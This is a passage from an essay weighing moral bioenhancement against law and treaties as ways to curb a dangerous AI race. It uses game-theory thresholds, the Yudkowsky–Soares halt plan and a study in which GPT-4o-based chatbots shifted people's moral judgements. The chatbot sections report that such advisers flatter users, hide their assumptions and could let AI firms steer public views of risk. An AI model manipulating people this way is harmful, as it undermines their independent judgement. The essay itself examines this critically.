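In the two-company game, a careful director's future is worth 110 to her. If greater prudence added 100 to the value of every future in which she survived, she would rush only when the risk was below 20/230, or 8.7%. Concern for her rival would have the same effect only if she gave his interests almost a third of the weight she gives her own.

Greater prudence would hardly reduce free riding, though. An American who gives $1,000 towards Shulman and Thornley's package gets safety worth one four-hundredth of a cent to her. If she valued her life twice as much, it would be worth one two-hundredth of a cent. She would have somewhat more reason to vote for a compulsory tax, but hardly any more reason to give.

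Patience could increase the danger in old leaders. Suppose a head of government in his mid-seventies has a 3% chance of dying each year, and AI carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, which falls by a tenth each year he delays the launch. Bostrom's formulas imply that he does best to wait about 13 years if he cares 10% less about each year than the one before. If a treatment made him care about every year equally, he would wait only about 8 years and launch at a 22% risk instead of 12%. He would launch sooner because he would give full weight to the centuries of life that AI might bring him, and so worry more about dying before he could have them.

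But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that the effect can reverse if AI makes life better as well as longer. If life after AI were twice as good, the impatient leader would wait less than four years and the patient one nearly eight. So it is hard to know in advance whether a more prudent old leader would be more careful.

### How much concern would change the race

Concern for others can restrain a director even when she is sure she will personally benefit overall. The table below uses the version of the game where each director's haste adds to the danger. It assumes that a stranger's life is worth 100 to the stranger, about what the director's life is worth to her.

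| What changes in the director | Risk below which she rushes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4% |
| She gives her rival a tenth of the weight she gives herself | 12.9% |
| She cares about humanity as a whole as much as about one close friend | 8.7% |
| She gives each of 8 billion strangers a billionth of the weight she gives herself | 2.2% |
| She gives each of them a hundred-millionth | 0.25% |

Slightly increasing a director's concern for her rival achieves little, but even a tiny concern for each stranger achieves a great deal if she multiplies it by the number of strangers. Feelings do not scale with numbers in this way, so a director who feels for humanity what she feels for one friend still rushes when the risk is 8%. Making her more sympathetic would therefore help less than getting her to do the multiplication and take the answer seriously.

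These figures also cast doubt on the idea that today's companies race because their leaders care too little about others. It is hard to believe that a laboratory head who puts the risk at 10% and keeps building gives a stranger less than a hundred-millionth of the weight he gives himself. He more likely keeps building because he expects someone else to build the system anyway.

If a laboratory director is right that the danger will be the same whatever she does, caring more about strangers gives her no reason to stop. She needs confidence that the other directors will take care. In one game-theoretic model of the race, with the risk at 20%, a director has to be at least 73% sure that her rival will take care before she does. A drug that made her more trusting but left her rival unchanged would only make her lose the race. Both directors would have to become trustworthy, and each would have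 to know that the other had. A treaty with inspections provides much the same assurance without moral enhancement.

Concern for strangers can also be a reason to rush. If rushing brought a successful AI one year sooner, it might save up to 62 million people. A director who believed this, and gave each living stranger a hundred-millionth of the weight she gave herself, would rush if the risk were below 1%, rather than 0.25%. Caring more about living people could lower this threshold only to about 0.8%. It would fall further only if she also cared about people not yet born.

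### Gambling with other people's lives

Concern for the young could correct an old leader's haste, because young people can wait for a safer launch. Concern for people who were not consulted need not involve adding up lives, because a director may think she has no right to endanger people without asking them.

Concern for the unborn is harder to limit. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares about everyone now alive waits about seven years, while a longtermist waits forty. During those 33 extra years, about 2 billion people would die, many of whom a successful AI might have saved. A powerful leader who felt this concern strongly could ask for sacrifices on that scale for people who might never exist. Strengthening concern for the unborn is therefore safer in voters, who have to persuade each other, than in one powerful person.

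AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a related complaint about the people who build AI today, arguing that total utilitarianism is common among them. If AIs could feel, and could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than humans can, a total utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. The essay cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

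These are one man's estimates, and most of the essay's other evidence concerns friendships, marriages and past membership of the effective altruism movement. By the essay's own account, possibly none of the people it names want humans to die out. But it identifies a real gap in the case for impartial concern. Giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, does not by itself favour humans, so a more impartial laboratory head might be less determined to keep humanity alive.

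The essay's alternative is "Eigenism", on which people should weight others' well-being by how closely connected they are to them. Most people already feel roughly this way, and the table suggests it could be enough to restrain a race, because even a tiny weight for distant strangers adds up. It would do less for people born 500 years from now, whose connection to anyone alive today is very weak. The essay also suggests that the government might one day keep utilitarians from influencing AI companies. That would let officials exclude people for their moral beliefs, and they could use the same power against other beliefs.

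### A few malicious people

Raising the average level of kindness would do little to stop the rare person who wants to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu argue that weapons of mass destruction worsen this problem because they kill at a distance, so attackers never see the blood that would naturally revolt them. They want stronger sympathy and a stronger sense of justice to take the place of that revulsion.

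In the earlier illustration, 800 people worldwide would release a deadly virus if they could. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of managing it in any year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 55% a year. A compulsory treatment that worked on 99% of them would cut that to 0.8%. If the treatment were voluntary, and four-fifths of ordinary people took it but only a fifth of the 800 did, the chance would fall only to 47%, even though the population as a whole had become much kinder.

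Controls on dangerous materials don't depend on who volunteers. If they made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the yearly danger would fall to about 8%, the same as curing 90% of the 800. Governments can also look for the attackers, and in *Unfit for the Future* Persson and Savulescu would give up a good deal of privacy for this. Sotala objects in *Book review* that they dismiss the right to privacy in four pages, and that surveillance would lead to discrimination against people with harmless tastes and make others ever more cautious. The objection is stronger against watching everyone than against watching those who buy the ingredients of a pathogen.

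### Who would have to change

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* proposes a way to avoid compelling everyone to be treated. Behaviour spreads from person to person somewhat as an infection does, so if enough people volunteered, bad conduct might have too few imitators to persist, even among those who had refused treatment. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people in much the same way. If each person who behaved badly would otherwise lead two others to do the same, treating just over half the population would be enough for the behaviour to die out.

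The idea assumes an effective treatment and agreement about what good behaviour is, and neither exists. Even with both, it would suit some dangers much better than others. Careless laboratory habits could spread and die out through imitation, but a lone terrorist can act without anyone imitating him.

It also assumes that enough people would volunteer. *Moral enhancement and the good life* (Zohny, 2018) describes cases in which better motives leave a person worse off, for instance because she gives up more for others. A selfish person would therefore take a pill for patience but not one for altruism. Altruism is a public good in Olson's sense, since nearly all the benefit of one person's dose goes to other people. Selfish citizens might vote for everyone to take the altruism pill and then try to avoid taking it themselves.

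Evolution also gives a reason to worry about enhancing altruism. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes Algernon's law, the principle that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably didn't help people leave descendants. Indiscriminate helpers have always been easy to exploit, and people with enhanced altruism would be too, unless most people around them also changed or laws protected them.

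To pass taxes and laws, only voters need to change, and only slightly. In the earlier example, a voter who gave each of her compatriots 0.07% of the weight she gave herself had enough reason to go and vote for a safety tax. Most people probably care that much already. They lack either belief in the danger or a candidate to vote for.

Laboratory heads and national leaders are few, so treating them would be cheap, but only people with still more power could make them accept it. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, thinks the real threat that moral bioenhancement poses to freedom is the power enhancers would have over the enhanced. Whoever chose a president's motives would in effect govern the country.

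### Drugs, embryos and chatbots

Persson and Savulescu say that finding effective biomedical methods of moral enhancement may take decades, and that using them may be quite risky at first. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation is likely to change only particular capacities, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy, for example, may make people kinder to their own group but harsher in retaliating against outsiders, which would be a bad effect to produce in the leaders of two rival nuclear powers.

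Persson and Savulescu expect enhancement to work best on children, which adds to the delay. If scientists perfected an embryo-based method in 2030 and every parent used it, then at about 130 million births a year, only about one adult in twenty would have the improved trait in 2050, and none of them would be older than twenty. The method would probably come later for kindness than for intelligence. As *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out, a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, and people can easily make themselves look generous on a questionnaire.

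Forecasts for AI are much shorter. Häggström reports in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* that two former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, think AIs may replace humans as the leading AI developers within a few years. If they are roughly right, the people who will make the important decisions are already adults, and genetic enhancement could help only with slower dangers or after a long pause in AI development. Persson and Savulescu might accept this, since they want humanity to survive for many centuries.

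Conversation with a chatbot is far quicker. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always argued from moral rules and one that always argued from the best overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

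People moved towards the view of whichever chatbot they had talked to. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by nearly 1.0 in their attachment to good consequences, both large effects. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.5 and 0.7. In a second experiment, the shift also affected people's opinions of public policies.

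This is much faster than embryo selection and probably safer than a drug, but it may not be moral enhancement. Participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered the chatbot's arguments. The experiments measured judgements, not whether anybody would give something up. *Rage against the authority machines* argues that an artificial adviser enhances people only if it makes them more motivated to act morally, and that telling them what to do is not enough. Kahane and colleagues also found that impartial beneficence is a separate trait from favouring good consequences in dilemmas.

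Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, adds that such advisers usually hide their moral assumptions, tend to flatter users and may weaken people's critical thinking. Many people already ask chatbots for moral guidance without telling anyone, although companies did not design chatbots for this. An AI company could therefore influence how the public feels about risk, including the risks it creates itself. If chatbots are to strengthen people's judgement, someone other than the companies should check what the chatbots teach.

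Gordon and colleagues think some of the more speculative methods of artificial help might make becoming a better person less of an achievement. This hardly matters for existential risk, because a careful laboratory head protects everyone equally well whether or not she deserves credit for her character.

### Enhanced researchers after a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would enhance intelligence first and leave motives mostly as they are. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they propose that governments first stop the development of advanced AI everywhere. Researchers "one or two steps beyond" Einstein would then spend years or decades working out how to make a superintelligence that wants what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's scientists to alchemists, who could not tell a theory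 that felt right from one that would turn lead into gold. Scientists ordinarily correct such mistakes by trial and error, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this would not prevent people from dying in 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot work alongside a race. They also want governments to explore other plans. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, lists possible methods, including repeated selection of embryos, gene editing in adult brains and brain–computer interfaces. The methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but they are still speculative.

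The plan makes strong assumptions about the researchers' motives. It treats humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that the cleverest people have much the same basic goodwill as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems to be manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, grow smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They think people have a fair chance of telling really kind people from "somewhat sociopathic" ones, but they admit that it is reasonable to fear a power grab.

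Persson and Savulescu would find this too hopeful, because they think ordinary human goodwill is what makes powerful technology dangerous. Choosing altruists would not be enough, since some of the people AI Frontiers fears are altruists whose concern extends to machines. A selection panel would need to look for loyalty to humanity and respect for consent as well as kindness. *HIA and X-risk part 2* judges it largely infeasible, and ethically fraught, to offer enhancement only to good people. If access can't be restricted, anyone who wanted to build a dangerous AI could use the technique too, and the halt would have to hold against much cleverer opponents.

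The halt rests mostly on self-interest, because everyone who doesn't want to die has a reason to support it. Whether that is enough depends on the risk and on a person's age. Suppose that enhanced researchers would need thirty years and would cut the risk to 10%, and that a successful AI would give people the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model. The parent, who is thirty-five, has about a 90% chance of living another thirty years. Waiting would be better for her if the risk today were above about 17%, or above about 9% if she valued each year 3% less than the one before. She puts the risk at 1%, so launching now would be better for her. Her mother, in her late eighties, would do better with a launch now at almost any level of risk. A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up therefore needs either very high estimates of the danger or considerable concern for younger and future people.

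The researchers could also weaken the selfish case for haste. Both tsvibt and the book's website suggest that cleverer humans might cure cancer or slow ageing themselves, which would leave less reason to gamble on AI. But those cures would also take decades, too long for the parent's mother.

Making the halt last is also difficult. Sterri and Skjelbred, who examine how to establish a long-lasting ban on advanced AI, doubt a proposal to build support for one by using AI accidents as warnings. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a different charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, that of eugenics. But parents who voluntarily select embryos are not doing what eugenicists did when they sterilised people by force. The charge would be more serious if a government decided which children humanity needed.

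### Law and education instead

Most of the traits in the first table have a substitute that doesn't require changing people. A director who would lose her winnings if she rushed doesn't need to love her rival, and an outside auditor can supply judgement that she lacks. Governments can also pass laws within a few years, and those laws affect adults immediately. A bad law is easier to repeal than a change to a generation's genes would be to reverse.

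Persson and Savulescu do not deny any of this, since their own proposal also relies on law and education. But they argue against relying on these alone, because the danger is too great to leave any possible remedy unexplored. They also think people may need stronger motives to accept the demands of a stricter morality, such as giving up some of their wealth for the poor and later generations.

The reply justifies paying for research, which costs little, but it doesn't show that humanity's survival depends on the results. The Montreal Protocol and compulsory union dues both worked without making anyone more altruistic. When people can see the danger and the rule binds everyone, their existing motives often suffice.

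Persson and Savulescu's case is stronger where nobody can enforce the rules. A president can ignore a treaty if no other country can punish hers, and a company that answers to nobody can ignore its own safety policy. It then matters a great deal whether the people in charge keep their promises. But citizens don't need a drug to get more trustworthy leaders, since they can vote for different ones, and a board can replace a chief executive within days. To choose well, voters and boards need some ability to judge character, which Yudkowsky and Soares's plan also requires, and they have to care whether the person they choose can be trusted with other people's lives.
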